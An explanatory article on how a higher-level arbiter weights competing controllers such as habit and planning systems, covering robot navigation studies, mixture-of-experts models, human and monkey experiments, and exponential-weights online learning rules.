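# Arbitration between controllers: how a higher system learns which subsystem to trust in each situation

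## What it means to arbitrate between controllers

Some learning systems contain several subsystems that can each propose what to do next. Arbitration determines how much each proposal counts. A delivery robot may have one program that repeats familiar routes and another that searches a map, and a person driving home may act from habit or think the route through. When the two disagree about the next turn, a higher system has to resolve the conflict, and it can do so well only if it has learned when each tends to be right.

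Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from the results of their actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened, for instance 1 when the robot reaches the right office and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from there on, so a corridor that gives no reward itself has a high value if it leads to the office. Values are estimates and can be wrong. The *prediction error* is the difference between what a system expected and what happened.

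A *controller* is a subsystem that can propose an action or an answer in a given situation. Depending on the field, it is also called an expert, sub-policy, option or base learner. The *arbiter*, also called a meta-controller, router, master or orchestrator, is the higher system that decides how much each controller counts. It tells cases apart by their *context*, the features of the situation that it can detect. For each controller it has a *track record*, a summary of how well that controller has predicted or performed in a given context, from which it computes a single number, the controller's *reliability*. The reliabilities determine each controller's *weight*, which is its share of influence over the action or the probability that the arbiter chooses it.

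### One decision, step by step

Suppose the delivery robot has two controllers. One is a habit, a table that stores how well each turn at each junction has worked out in the past. Reading the table takes almost no time. The other is a planner, which holds a map and searches through possible routes before every turn. It is slow, but it can use a new fact about the building immediately. The robot has worked in one building for a year and has just started in another.

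In the old building, it comes to a junction on its way to the mailroom. The habit proposes going left and forecasts arrival in 40 seconds. The planner proposes going right and forecasts 35. The arbiter classifies the context as "familiar building" and looks up how accurate each controller's forecasts have been there. The habit's recent forecasts were off by 3 seconds on average and the planner's by 6, because the planner often has to cut its search short. If the weights are inversely proportional to these errors, the habit gets two thirds and the planner one third. The arbiter can now mix the two proposals or select one. Here it selects the habit's proposal, even though the planner forecast an earlier arrival, because it compares the accuracy of past forecasts and ignores which current forecast is better.

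The robot turns left and arrives after 50 seconds, 10 seconds off the habit's prediction. The arbiter moves the habit's average error a tenth of the way toward 10, from 3 to 3.7, which lowers the habit's weight at the next such junction from 0.67 to 0.62. The planner's average error doesn't change, because its prediction for the right turn wasn't tested.

In the new building, the habit's forecasts are carried over from other corridors and miss by 30 seconds, while the planner's miss by 10, so the same arbiter gives the planner a weight of three quarters. Before the first few deliveries, the arbiter has no record of these errors and needs a default. The arbitration model in *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning* provides one: the planner's share of control tends to rise with each situation that is new within a recent stretch of memory and fall with each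 repeat.

Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues (2020), in *How to reduce computation time while sparing performance during robot navigation?*, built a robot much like this one. It learned to find a goal in an arena of 2.6 by 9.5 metres, which it had earlier divided into a few dozen places. The context is the place where the robot stands. For each place, the arbiter keeps a separate record of how decisive each controller's choices have become there and how long the controller takes to compute. Unlike in the example above, the arbiter picks a controller before either has worked out a proposal, and only the chosen one computes. This saves a lot of computation, because the planner needs about 1,000 times as much as the habit. Massi, Barthélemy and colleagues (2022) cite this ratio for the same design in *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics*.

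In simulations based on the real robot's movements, the arbiter relied mostly on the habit until the robot first found the goal, and then on the planner. The habit meanwhile learned from the results of the planner's choices, and from about the 800th action the arbiter relied mostly on the habit again. When the researchers moved the goal at action 1,600, the same sequence repeated. Over the whole run, the system collected about as much reward as the planner alone but used about 500 seconds of computing instead of 1,750. An arbiter that picked controllers at random collected less reward, so the benefit did not come merely from having two controllers. The early reliance on the habit was partly an accident of the starting values the researchers had chosen, which made the habit's choices decisive slightly sooner, before either controller had any information about where the goal was.

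### Three speeds of learning

Such a system learns at three levels. The first is the controllers themselves. The habit's table changes after every turn but needs many passes through a corridor before it works well, while the planner's map improves with each new observation. The second is the weights, which change as the records change, and a handful of deliveries can shift them. The third is the rule that updates the weights, which usually changes most slowly. In the example, this rule moves an average error one tenth of the way toward the latest error. Experience in fifty buildings might show that one tenth is too slow wherever people keep rearranging the furniture, and a system that could learn from this would raise the figure to perhaps three tenths.

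Only this last kind of change is meta-learning in the strict sense, in which training over many tasks gives the system a way of learning within each new task. Researchers often use "meta" more loosely. *Learning to Sequence Robot Behaviors for Visual Navigation* (2018) uses "meta-policy" for an arbiter that switches a wheeled robot between two navigation policies. Through training, the arbiter came to run one policy along straight stretches, where that policy is strong, and to prefer the other in a second environment. It learned in its weights which controller to use where. The "meta-controller" of Dromnelle and colleagues is a similar case. One constant in its rule governs how much computing time counts against a controller, and the researchers set it to 7 by hand after comparing alternatives, so any meta-learning was done by them and not by the system.

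### Designs that resemble arbitration

Many robots choose between controllers using a fixed priority order. For example, avoiding a collision takes priority over following the corridor, which takes priority over heading for the goal. The designer sets this order in advance, and it doesn't change with how well each controller has performed. This is often the better choice for safety functions, since few people would want a robot to learn from experience how much weight to give collision avoidance.

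Plain averaging gives each controller a fixed weight, so a delivery robot that used it would rely on habit as much in the new building as in the old one. In animals, averaging is harder to tell apart from arbitration because researchers have to infer the process from behaviour. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* fits rival models to the choices of monkeys. The simplest model uses a fixed weight to combine a system that learns about stimuli with one that learns about actions. In the arbitration models, the weight changes on every trial with the reliability of the two systems.

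In other hierarchies, the top level sets goals. *Probabilistic Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the feudal scheme, in which a "manager" makes the high-level decisions and "workers" produce the low-level actions. A manager can send the robot to the stairwell without information about whether the habit or the planner predicts better on the way there. The options framework, in which an upper level decides when a lower-level policy starts and stops, is closer to arbitration. The upper level is arbitrating if it starts a policy because that policy has worked well from similar positions before, but not if it follows a fixed script.

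### Mixing and selecting

An arbiter can mix the controllers' proposals into a compromise. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* models the action as a weighted sum of the controllers' actions, with larger weights for controllers that have made smaller recent prediction errors. An arbiter can instead select one controller by drawing at random, using the weights as probabilities. The robot of Dromnelle and colleagues works this way, as do the policies of Ren and colleagues, where each weight is the probability of activating a given sub-policy.

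Mixing has a statistical advantage when the controllers estimate the same quantity. If one forecast of the arrival time is too high and the other too low, some of the error cancels. But mixing actions can fail even when each action would work. Suppose a pillar stands in the corridor, and the habit steers 30 degrees left while the planner steers 30 degrees right. Either course would clear the pillar, but an equally weighted mixture steers straight into it. More generally, *E0* (2025) states that a single model trained to minimise the squared distance to demonstrated actions outputs their mean in each situation. When the demonstrations fall into separate clusters, that mean lies in the gap between them.

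The failure does occur on real robots, though less often than you would expect from the arithmetic. Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*, trained a robot arm to reach for a bottle behind an obstacle, using 48 demonstrations, half passing on each side. A network that outputs a single answer failed through averaging in 7.0% of 200 trials. The proposed networks, which output a mixture of several candidate movements, failed this way in 0 to 2.5% of trials. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a navigation task with two doors in which a single-answer model mostly kept to the lower door and hit the wall in some runs, whereas a model that can represent both routes used both. The failure is probably less frequent than expected because once a robot drifts slightly to one side, most of the demonstrations that match its situation go in one direction,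 which breaks the tie. The geometry is the same for separate controllers, although in both experiments the averaging happened inside one network.

An arbiter that selects one controller at a time has to keep its choice for a while. If it draws a new one at every step, it may steer left, then right, then left again, and reach the pillar anyway. Rapid changes can also cause problems when an arbiter mixes controllers. In a second task, grasping a moving object, the arm used by Fujita and colleagues sometimes vibrated, which they attribute to fast fluctuations in the weights that blended its candidate movements. A function that made the weights change more gradually reduced the vibration, but the arm then missed more grasps.

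If the controllers rate the same set of actions on the same scale, the arbiter can also mix their values instead of their actions. Suppose the habit controller rates left at 0.9, straight on at 0 and right at 0.7, and the planner rates them at 0.6, 0 and 0.9. The equal-weight averages are 0.75, 0 and 0.8, so the robot goes right. The arbiter cannot choose straight on, because both controllers rate it at 0.

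### Two origins

The choice between mixing and selecting was central to one of the two works from which most later research descends. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to prevent interference: when one neural network learns several different subtasks, training on one disturbs the others. They divided the work among several small networks, the experts, and added a *gate*, a further network that maps the context straight to weights. Earlier systems of this kind had blended the experts' outputs and trained everything on the error of the blend,

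E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ‖²,

where d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its weight. Jacobs and his co-authors replaced this with the error to expect if the gate picks one expert at random according to the weights,

E = Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖².

In the pillar example, suppose the desired angle is 30 degrees to the left (−30) and two equally weighted experts propose +90 and −150. Their blend is exactly −30, so the first formula gives an error of zero, although each proposal is 120 degrees off. The second gives an error of 14,400. The first formula teaches each expert to cancel the error the others leave, while the second requires each to be right by itself. An expert that does better than the weighted average on a case gains weight for that case. Using a refinement of the second formula, mixtures of experts learned to distinguish four vowels, on data from 75 speakers, as accurately as ordinary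 networks of similar size and in about half as many training passes. Such a gate has no explicit table of past results; training stores the experts' track record in its connections. Bock and Fine (2014) point out in *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals* that the gate both gives accurate experts more influence over the response and influences which expert learns from which case.

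The other origin is in neuroscience, where Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, asked why an animal should have both a habit system and a planning system, and how it should choose when they disagree. Their evidence came largely from rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters then made the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and tested whether the rats still pressed. Rats pressed much less after moderate training but kept pressing after long training, as expected if a stored value with no information about the food itself controls the action.

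In the model of Daw and colleagues, each system estimates an action's value and its own uncertainty about that estimate, and the more certain estimate is used even if it is lower. The planner makes better use of scarce data because each new experience immediately affects all its estimates, so it is more certain early in training. But every further step of its search adds some computational error. The habit system learns slowly, but reading out a stored number adds no such error, so for actions several steps away from the reward it eventually becomes more certain than the planner. The simulations reproduced this shift from planning to habit with training. They also reproduced the finding that rats that had learned two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to a change in a food's value even after long training, which the model explains by their experience being spread more thinly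 over more actions. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the qualitative pattern and did not attempt a close numerical fit, and they acknowledged that there was little evidence about where in the brain the arbitration happens.

*Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (2021) later combined the architecture of the networks with the question about brains. It proposes that the brain tracks how reliable each system's predictions are and allocates control by comparing their reliability. It also proposes that the brain favors simpler systems over more complex ones. On that account, a delivery robot whose habit and planner predicted equally well would follow the habit, the simpler of the two.

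## How a controller's track record is measured

The delivery robot's arbiter scored each controller by how many seconds its forecasts were off. Other arbiters use the certainty of a controller's estimate, the amount of reward it predicts, or how quickly and decisively it reaches a choice. The same controller can score differently on different measures. Researchers have built several of these measures into robots and models of how people and monkeys choose, so there is some evidence about which ones work.

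### Averages of past errors

The most direct measure is a running average of squared prediction errors. In the model in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, the arbiter updates each controller's average, U, after every outcome:

U(new) = γ U(old) + (1 − γ) × (prediction error)²

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how long old errors keep counting. Squaring gives large misses extra importance, so an error of 0.6 adds as much as four errors of 0.3. The arbiter then turns the averages into weights with a *softmax*, a function that converts any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

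wᵢ = exp(−Uᵢ/ν) / Σⱼ exp(−Uⱼ/ν)

Suppose the habit's average error is 0.04 and the planner's is 0.16. The habit then gets 77% of the weight if ν = 0.1 and 98% if ν = 0.03. The constant ν therefore sets how much better a controller must be before it takes over.

In the experiment, 33 people learned which of two fruits a cartoon character preferred. The characters differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation, but only two of these features mattered in each block of trials, and participants did not know which. The model had four controllers. One tracked all eight combinations of the three features, and each of the others tracked the four combinations of one pair of features. When the researchers fitted the model to people's choices, the controller that tracked the relevant pair got the most weight, followed by the one that tracked everything. People who learned faster also had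 a smaller ν, meaning that they shifted more sharply to the controller that predicted best.

These results are consistent with arbitration but don't establish it. In a direct comparison, a single controller often explained people's choices more simply than the mixture did, and the researchers caution that people may not compute anything like it.

Unlike many arbiters, the model scores all four controllers on the action taken, including those that would have preferred another. In the earlier example, the planner had forecast only the result of turning right, so its record stayed the same after the robot turned left. If the arbiter also recorded what the planner expected from a left turn, both controllers' records would grow with every delivery.

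### Uncertainty about an estimate

An arbiter can also use the controller's uncertainty about its own estimate, as in the model of Daw and colleagues. This *posterior uncertainty* is the range of values that remain plausible given all the controller's data.

A controller's posterior uncertainty can differ greatly from its average error. Suppose a lift works on a random half of all days. After hundreds of trips, the habit system may have almost no uncertainty left about the 50% chance. But each forecast of 0.5 still misses by 0.5, because the outcome is either 1 (the lift works) or 0 (it doesn't). An arbiter that averages the size of these errors gives the habit system a lower rating for randomness that no controller could predict.

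In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) used *precision* to study how people weigh advice against their own estimates. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. The weight of the advice is its precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. If the variance is 1 for the advice and 4 for the person's own estimate, the precisions are 1 and 0.25, and the advice gets 80% of the weight.

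The researchers asked 48 volunteers to predict whether the next card in a lottery would be blue or green, and to bet between one and ten points on each prediction. Volunteers could use the colours of earlier cards and videos of an adviser who knew more than they did but was not always helpful. The researchers varied separately how often the card odds and the adviser's helpfulness changed. Of nine models, the one that best explained the volunteers' choices used the ratio of precisions and also tracked how quickly each source was changing. Its probability was 0.63, compared with 0.15 for a version that ignored the rate of change and at most 0.06 for any model with a single source. The size of the bets also varied with the ratio. But the best model included a preference for advice that did not depend on how reliable the advice was, so the weight a person gives a source may reflect more than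 its track record.

Full ranges of plausible values take a lot of computation, especially for a planner with a large map. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, point out that a habit is worth having because it saves computation, and an arbiter that needs a lot of computation would cancel that benefit. This is a reason to look for approximations that need less.

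### Surprise about places and about rewards

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed one such approximation in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*. A "model-based" system is a planner that uses a model of the world, and a "model-free" system is a habit system that only stores values. According to Kim and colleagues, the arbiter keeps a running tally of each system's prediction errors, but the two systems make different kinds of error.

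A controller is considered more reliable when its prediction errors are smaller. These are *reward prediction errors* for the habit, which predicts rewards, and *state prediction errors* for the planner, which predicts where each action leads. Suppose an action takes the robot to the mailroom corridor 90% of the time and to one other place the rest of the time, and the planner has learned these odds. Its error is 0.1 when the robot reaches the corridor and 0.9 when it doesn't, which averages 0.18 over many trips. If both places are equally likely, the average error is 0.5, however well the planner has learned the odds.

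The arbiter then adjusts P, the planner's share of control:

dP/dt = φ(1 − P) − ψP

φ is the rate at which control passes from the habit to the planner, and ψ is the rate in the other direction. An unreliable habit raises φ, and an unreliable planner raises ψ. Kim and colleagues give the formula φ = A/(1 + exp(Bx)), where x is the habit's reliability and A and B are constants fitted to each person. For example, if A = 0.6 and B = 2 for both rates, a habit with a reliability of 0 gives φ = 0.3, and a planner with a reliability of 0.8 gives ψ of about 0.1.

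If the reliabilities stay the same, P settles where the two flows are equal:

φ(1 − P) = ψP, so P = φ/(φ + ψ) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75

The planner ends up with 75% of control. If it starts with 50% and the arbiter updates once per trial, its share rises to 60%, 66% and then about 70%, closing 40% of the remaining gap each time. Dividing both rates by ten would lead to the same 75%, but each trial would close only 4% of the remaining gap. The rates therefore determine both the final balance and how fast the system reaches it. Softmax weights, by contrast, change as soon as the averages do.

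Kim and colleagues asked whether task difficulty matters in addition to the reliability of the two systems. Twenty-four people, 22 of them in a brain scanner, made two choices per trial to reach coloured tokens. The tokens' cash values changed on every trial, which favours planning because the best choice on one trial may lead to a nearly worthless token on the next. The researchers varied whether a choice led to its usual destination 90% or 50% of the time, and whether the second choice had two or four options.

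People planned more when they had extra options, although the researchers had expected the options to overload the planner and push people toward habit. In the best of the 117 versions of the model they compared, going from two to four options doubles φ. In the example above, this would raise φ to 0.6 and the planner's share from 75% to 86%. Random destinations lowered the planner's share and tended to cancel the effect of the extra options. People seem to put more effort into planning when a problem gets harder, if their map is still good enough to make it worthwhile.

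It is less clear that the amount of computation explains the result. With four options, people try each one less often, so the habit is learned from less data and may also become less accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. People could therefore shift toward planning because the habit is less accurate, even if they ignored how hard planning was.

In the scans, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, a region toward the side and front of the brain, followed the reliability of both systems, and most closely the higher of the two. The signal was weaker when there were four options, and the model that included complexity matched activity in this region better than the 2014 model did. These correlations make the region a good candidate for the arbiter, but they can't show that it arbitrates.

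### Expected reward as a measure

Measures based on error size penalise good controllers for bad luck. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* suggests that monkeys use a measure less sensitive to luck. In each block of 80 trials, the monkeys chose between two new pictures, one on each side of a screen. In some blocks, one picture gave juice more often, whichever side it was on, and in others, one side did, whichever picture was there. The monkeys had no cue about which kind of block they were in, and the better and worse options swapped without warning at some point between trials 30 and 50.

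Using models with a picture controller and a side controller, the researchers compared four measures of reliability:

- the size of the reward prediction error, with smaller errors counting as more reliable
- the value that a controller gives to the chosen option
- the difference between its values for the two options
- the sum of those two values

The value of the chosen option fitted the monkeys' choices best. An example shows why. Suppose pictures matter in this block, and the picture controller correctly expects juice with a probability of 0.8 while the side controller expects it with a probability of 0.5. When juice arrives, their errors are 0.2 and 0.5, and the picture controller gains weight. When it doesn't, their errors are 0.8 and 0.5, and the side controller gains weight even though it is the wrong one to trust. The picture controller's error is still smaller by 0.18 on average.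 If the better picture brings juice only 60% of the time, and the picture controller has learned this, the difference falls to 0.02, which would be very hard to detect within one block.

Comparing the expected values avoids these swings. The picture controller leads 0.8 to 0.5, or 0.6 to 0.5, whether or not juice arrives on a particular trial. The outcome affects the comparison only because each controller gradually learns from it.

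After each trial in the model, the weight moves toward the controller that appears more reliable and drifts slightly back toward a starting value. The study also included monkeys with damage to one of two brain regions. On the mixed task, the picture controller's starting weight was 0.37 in healthy monkeys and 0.18 in monkeys with damage to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and learning. In the monkeys with amygdala damage, the weight also moved toward the right controller no faster than toward the wrong one.

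Damage to the ventral striatum, which is involved in learning from rewards, had a different effect. The picture values influenced choices less, so the monkeys relied more on sides, but their arbitration stayed largely intact. In both groups, the value of the chosen option remained a better measure than the size of the error.

The groups had only four and three monkeys, and the weights come from fitting a model to the monkeys' choices. But simulations support the explanation for the amygdala. Lowering the starting weight to 0.18 made the model choose worse, without any change to how it learned.

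### Decisiveness and computing cost

The robots of Dromnelle and colleagues use none of these forecasts. Their arbiter measures how decisive a controller is by its *entropy*, which is high when the controller spreads its probabilities evenly over many actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The robot can move in eight directions. If a controller gives them equal probabilities, its entropy is 3 bits. If it gives one direction 90% and splits the rest evenly, its entropy is about 0.75 bits. Massi and colleagues score each controller as −(H + κC), where H is the entropy, C is the controller's computation time, and κ is the weight given to that time. Both H and C are running averages, so the arbiter can select a controller before either has computed anything for the current decision.

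κ grows as the habit becomes more decisive. Suppose the planner has an entropy of 0.5 and a cost of 1, and the habit has a cost near zero. Early on, the habit's entropy is 3 and κ is 0.1, so the habit scores −3, the planner scores −0.6, and the robot plans. Later, the habit's entropy has fallen to 0.75 and κ has risen to 1, so the habit scores −0.75 and the planner −1.5. The habit takes over even though the planner is still slightly more decisive. If κ didn't change, a fast habit could take over before it had learned anything.

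The first experiments, in which the robot earned most of the planner's reward with less than a third of the computing time, also included dead ends and new obstacles. Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing computational cost during robot navigation and human-robot interaction*, extended the approach to robots that interact with people.

Massi and colleagues later tested how much computing each controller needs. They ran simulations of 4,000 actions, using a map that a real robot had made, and moved the goal after 1,600 actions. The planner alone earned the most reward and used the most computing, while the habit alone earned the least and used the least. The original combination came out about halfway between them in both reward and computing. They then limited the planner to 100 steps of simulated experience per decision and had the habit replay up to 100 remembered moves.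 This version earned more reward than the original combination and used less computing. It also came closest to the ideal of earning as much reward as the planner with as little computing as the habit.

The runner-up, however, was a planner working alone with a limit of 200 steps, so much of the saving can come from cutting the search short, without an arbiter. Because every combination in the comparison used the same score, the results don't show how much the cost term contributed.

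Models of people often leave out the computation saved by stopping the planner. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the planner computes values on every trial, even when habit mostly controls behavior. The researchers found no sign in people's choices that planning had stopped during the task, but they suspect that it does stop in everyday life, where circumstances change more slowly.

### Accurate but useless controllers

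A controller can predict its own results perfectly and still be a bad choice. Suppose the delivery robot has a faulty controller that always turns left toward a locked door and always correctly forecasts that the delivery will fail. A second controller forecasts a 70% chance of success and delivers 70% of its parcels. The second is clearly better, but the first scores higher on most measures of reliability.

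| Measure | What earns a good score | Does the faulty controller score well? |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | Small recent misses | Yes. Its average is 0, against 0.21 for the better controller, which gives it 89% of the weight when ν = 0.1. |
| Posterior uncertainty | A narrow range of plausible values | Yes, after enough visits to the locked door. |
| Reward prediction error | Rewards that match the forecast | Yes. It expects nothing and gets nothing. |
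| State prediction error | Arriving where expected | Yes, if it also forecasts that it will end up at the door. |
| Entropy and computing cost | A clear preference, reached quickly | Yes, if it strongly prefers turning left. No, if it rates every turn as equally bad. |
| Value of the chosen option | A high expected reward | No. It expects 0, and the better controller expects 0.7. |

How much harm this does depends on what the weight controls. In the models of Daw and colleagues and of Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, the arbiter weighs the controllers' estimates of how good each action is. An accurate forecast of failure is then useful, because it lowers the estimated value of turning left and the robot goes another way. The harm comes when a controller gets to choose the action because its forecasts are accurate, since the robot then keeps driving to the locked door. Even an arbiter that only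 combines estimates needs some care, because a controller's record may come entirely from the locked door and its estimates for other turns may be poor.

The value of the chosen option avoids this problem but has the opposite one, because it favours controllers that expect too much. Suppose one controller always expects success and delivers 20% of its parcels. It will outrank the controller that expects 70% and achieves it. The algebra shows why. If R is the reward and V₁ and V₂ are the two expected values, the difference between the signed errors is

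(R − V₂) − (R − V₁) = V₁ − V₂

The reward cancels out, so the comparison doesn't directly check the controllers' values against what happened. This causes little harm in the monkey model, because both controllers keep learning from the same rewards and an inflated value soon falls. The risk is greater if a controller's values are fixed, or if it learned them in a simulator that was easier than the real building.

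Entropy doesn't directly measure results either. The robot built by Dromnelle and colleagues relied on its habit early on only because the starting values made the habit decisive sooner.

One remedy is to record whether a controller has succeeded in a given context, separately from how well it predicted the result. In *Toward Self-Aware Robots* (2018), Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a robot would learn when each of its skills applies and make a plan when none does. They had not yet validated the complete architecture.

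### Differences between people

Most of these studies identify the one model that best fits a whole group, which can hide large differences between individuals. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, looked for those differences in two online studies, with 126 and 493 participants. On each of 160 trials, participants watched another player pick one of two boxes to get a coloured token. They then chose a token themselves and saw how many points it earned. The other player knew which colour was more valuable, so participants could learn by watching as well as from their own results.

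On average, people adjusted to the quality of the information. When their own recent results were inconsistent, they relied less on those results and more on the other player. When the other player's boxes gave unpredictable tokens, they mainly relied less on watching that player. Making the size of the rewards more variable had no detectable effect on this balance, but people relied more on their own experience after a large reward than after a small one. This fits a measure based on value better than one based only on accuracy.

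The researchers then found the best model for each person. In the larger study, 27% of participants shifted their weights with the reliability of the two sources, as an arbiter would. Another 32% mixed the sources in fixed proportions, 19% relied only on watching, and 5% relied only on their own results. The remaining 17% showed no learning of either kind. The shares were quite different in the smaller study, where only 11% used a fixed mixture and 32% relied only on watching.

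Across everyone in the larger study, models with shifting weights and fixed weights predicted new choices almost equally well, with average accuracies of 60.8% and 60.7%. But the two models described different people, which reporting only the more accurate one would have obscured. The people who shifted their weights also learned fastest after the valuable colour changed. Some people therefore probably arbitrate by reliability, but we can't assume that everyone does.

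### The dispute over two systems

A more basic objection to much of this research is that people may not have a habit system and a planning system to arbitrate between. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Collins and Cockburn argue that researchers have been too quick to treat two kinds of algorithm as two parts of the mind. Learning draws on many processes, including working memory, and a model with only two systems has to assign all their effects to one or the other.

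In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare re-examined a task that also involves two choices in a row and had been the main source of evidence that people mix habit with planning. When they gave participants more detailed instructions, the apparent influence of habit almost disappeared. They also showed that a pure planner that misunderstands the task can appear to mix planning with habit. It may repeat a choice after a reward, as habit would, even when the task's true structure gives no reason to.

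*Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) proposes that an action becomes habitual because the animal has repeated it, and that the habit stores no forecast of reward. If this is right, a habit has no reward prediction error, so the arbiter of Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty could not compute the habit's reliability. An arbiter based on entropy could still work, because a habit of this kind can favor one action strongly or only slightly.

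Kim and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their participants' choices were biased in a way that habit alone would not produce, and brain scans linked the two kinds of prediction error to different regions. But the choice bias doesn't rule out the possibility, raised by Feher da Silva and Hare, that people only plan. The researchers also used a model that already contained two systems to compute the signals they looked for in the scans. And in their best model, the habit system stores a separate set of values for each colour of token, so its choice can change as soon as a different colour becomes the most valuable, whereas the classic test of a habit is that it fails to change in this way.

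The monkey experiment is a stronger reply, because its two controllers learn in the same way and differ only in whether they track pictures or sides. When pictures alone determined the reward, the monkeys tended to respond more consistently to sides in blocks where they responded less consistently to pictures. This trade-off was almost absent in simulations with only a picture controller (coefficient −0.007), but it appeared in simulations with two controllers, whether their weights were fixed (−0.065) or changing (−0.089). This is good evidence that more than one controller influenced the monkeys' choices, and it doesn't depend on dividing the mind into habit and planning.

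## Rules that set the weights from past results

The arbiters described so far turn track records into weights using rules that researchers fitted to behaviour or tuned on a robot. Online learning theory, which studies decisions made one after another, instead starts from a guarantee that limits how much worse an arbiter can do than the best of its controllers. The difference between their performances is the arbiter's *regret*. If the arbiter makes 130 mistakes in a year and the best single controller would have made 100, the regret is 30.

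### Exponential weights

The standard rule is Hedge, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces to work in the 1990s by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Freund and Schapire. After every round, each controller receives a loss between 0 and 1. If Lᵢ is controller i's total loss so far, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ)

The *learning rate* η sets how sharply the weights respond to losses. The formula is the softmax from the previous section, applied to total losses instead of averages, so a small difference in loss per round grows into a large difference in weight. Suppose η is 0.136 and one controller loses 0.1 more per round than another. After 100 rounds, their totals differ by 10, and the better controller has about 4 times the weight of the other. After 1,000 rounds, it has about 800,000 times the weight.

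For example, three of the delivery robot's controllers (the habit, the planner and a timetable) forecast before each trip whether the lift will be busy. The loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. With η = 0.69, each mistake halves a controller's weight, and the arbiter then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| Round | Weights of habit, planner, timetable | Wrong forecasts | Arbiter's expected loss |
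|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | planner, timetable | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | timetable | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | habit, timetable | 0.71 |

After round 3, the weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The arbiter's expected losses add up to 1.63. The habit and the planner each made one mistake, so the regret is 0.63.

The proof of the general guarantee follows W, the sum of the weights before rescaling, as in *Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time* (2018). With N controllers, W starts at N. After T rounds it is at least exp(−ηL_best), because the best controller's own weight is part of the sum. But W also shrinks whenever the arbiter loses. If the arbiter's expected loss in a round is m, a standard inequality shows that the round multiplies W by at most exp(−ηm + η²/8). Over all T rounds, this gives

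exp(−ηL_best) ≤ W ≤ N exp(−ηL_arbiter + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L_arbiter − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The term (ln N)/η accounts for the regret from moving away from equal weights too slowly, and ηT/8 accounts for the regret from overreacting to single results. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). The regret is then at most √((T/2) ln N), a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire.

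For 10 controllers and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136, each term is about 17, and the regret is at most about 34. The bound holds wherever the losses come from, even if an opponent picks them to cause trouble. It also grows slowly as controllers are added, rising only to 59 with 1,000 of them.

### Adding context

Hedge in this form uses the same weights everywhere. The simplest way to add context is to run a separate copy for each context, so that the robot has one set of weights for the old building and another for the new one. The arbiter's benchmark is then the best controller in each context, which is a higher standard than the best controller overall.

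However, each copy learns only from its own rounds. If the 1,000 rounds fall evenly into 20 contexts, each copy has 50 rounds and a regret bound of 7.6. The 20 bounds add up to 152, compared with 34 for a single copy that learns from every round. In general, S equally common contexts multiply the total bound by √S. Finer contexts therefore help only if using a different controller in each one reduces the loss by more than the extra regret.

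Contexts can also overlap, as when a delivery is both at night and in the new building. Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth (1997) developed algorithms for experts that make predictions only in some rounds, called *specialists* or *sleeping experts*. One specialist might be "the planner, at night" and another "the habit, in the new building". *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) credits the sleeping-experts model to Blum, also in 1997.

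In each round, only the specialists that are awake contribute, and only their weights change. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version in which each change depends on how well the specialist did relative to the combined prediction. Suppose three specialists have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is asleep. The arbiter gives the first two 62.5% and 37.5% of the influence. If the first is wrong, the arbiter halves its weight to 0.25, then rescales the two active weights to 0.36 and 0.44 so that they still add up to 0.8. The sleeping specialist keeps its 0.2.

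The regret against a specialist counts only the rounds in which it was awake. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) points out that comparing with the best fixed expert over all rounds would make little sense, because that expert may not have been available. Someone still has to decide when each specialist is awake, and the regret bound depends on that choice in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), which applies the method to weather forecasts.

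### Seeing only the chosen controller's result

Hedge requires a loss for every controller in every round. These losses are easy to obtain when all the controllers forecast the same event, but a robot that turns left cannot observe how long the right turn would have taken. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine played. Auer and colleagues extended exponential weights to this setting in 2002 with the algorithms EXP3 and EXP4, as *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) recounts.

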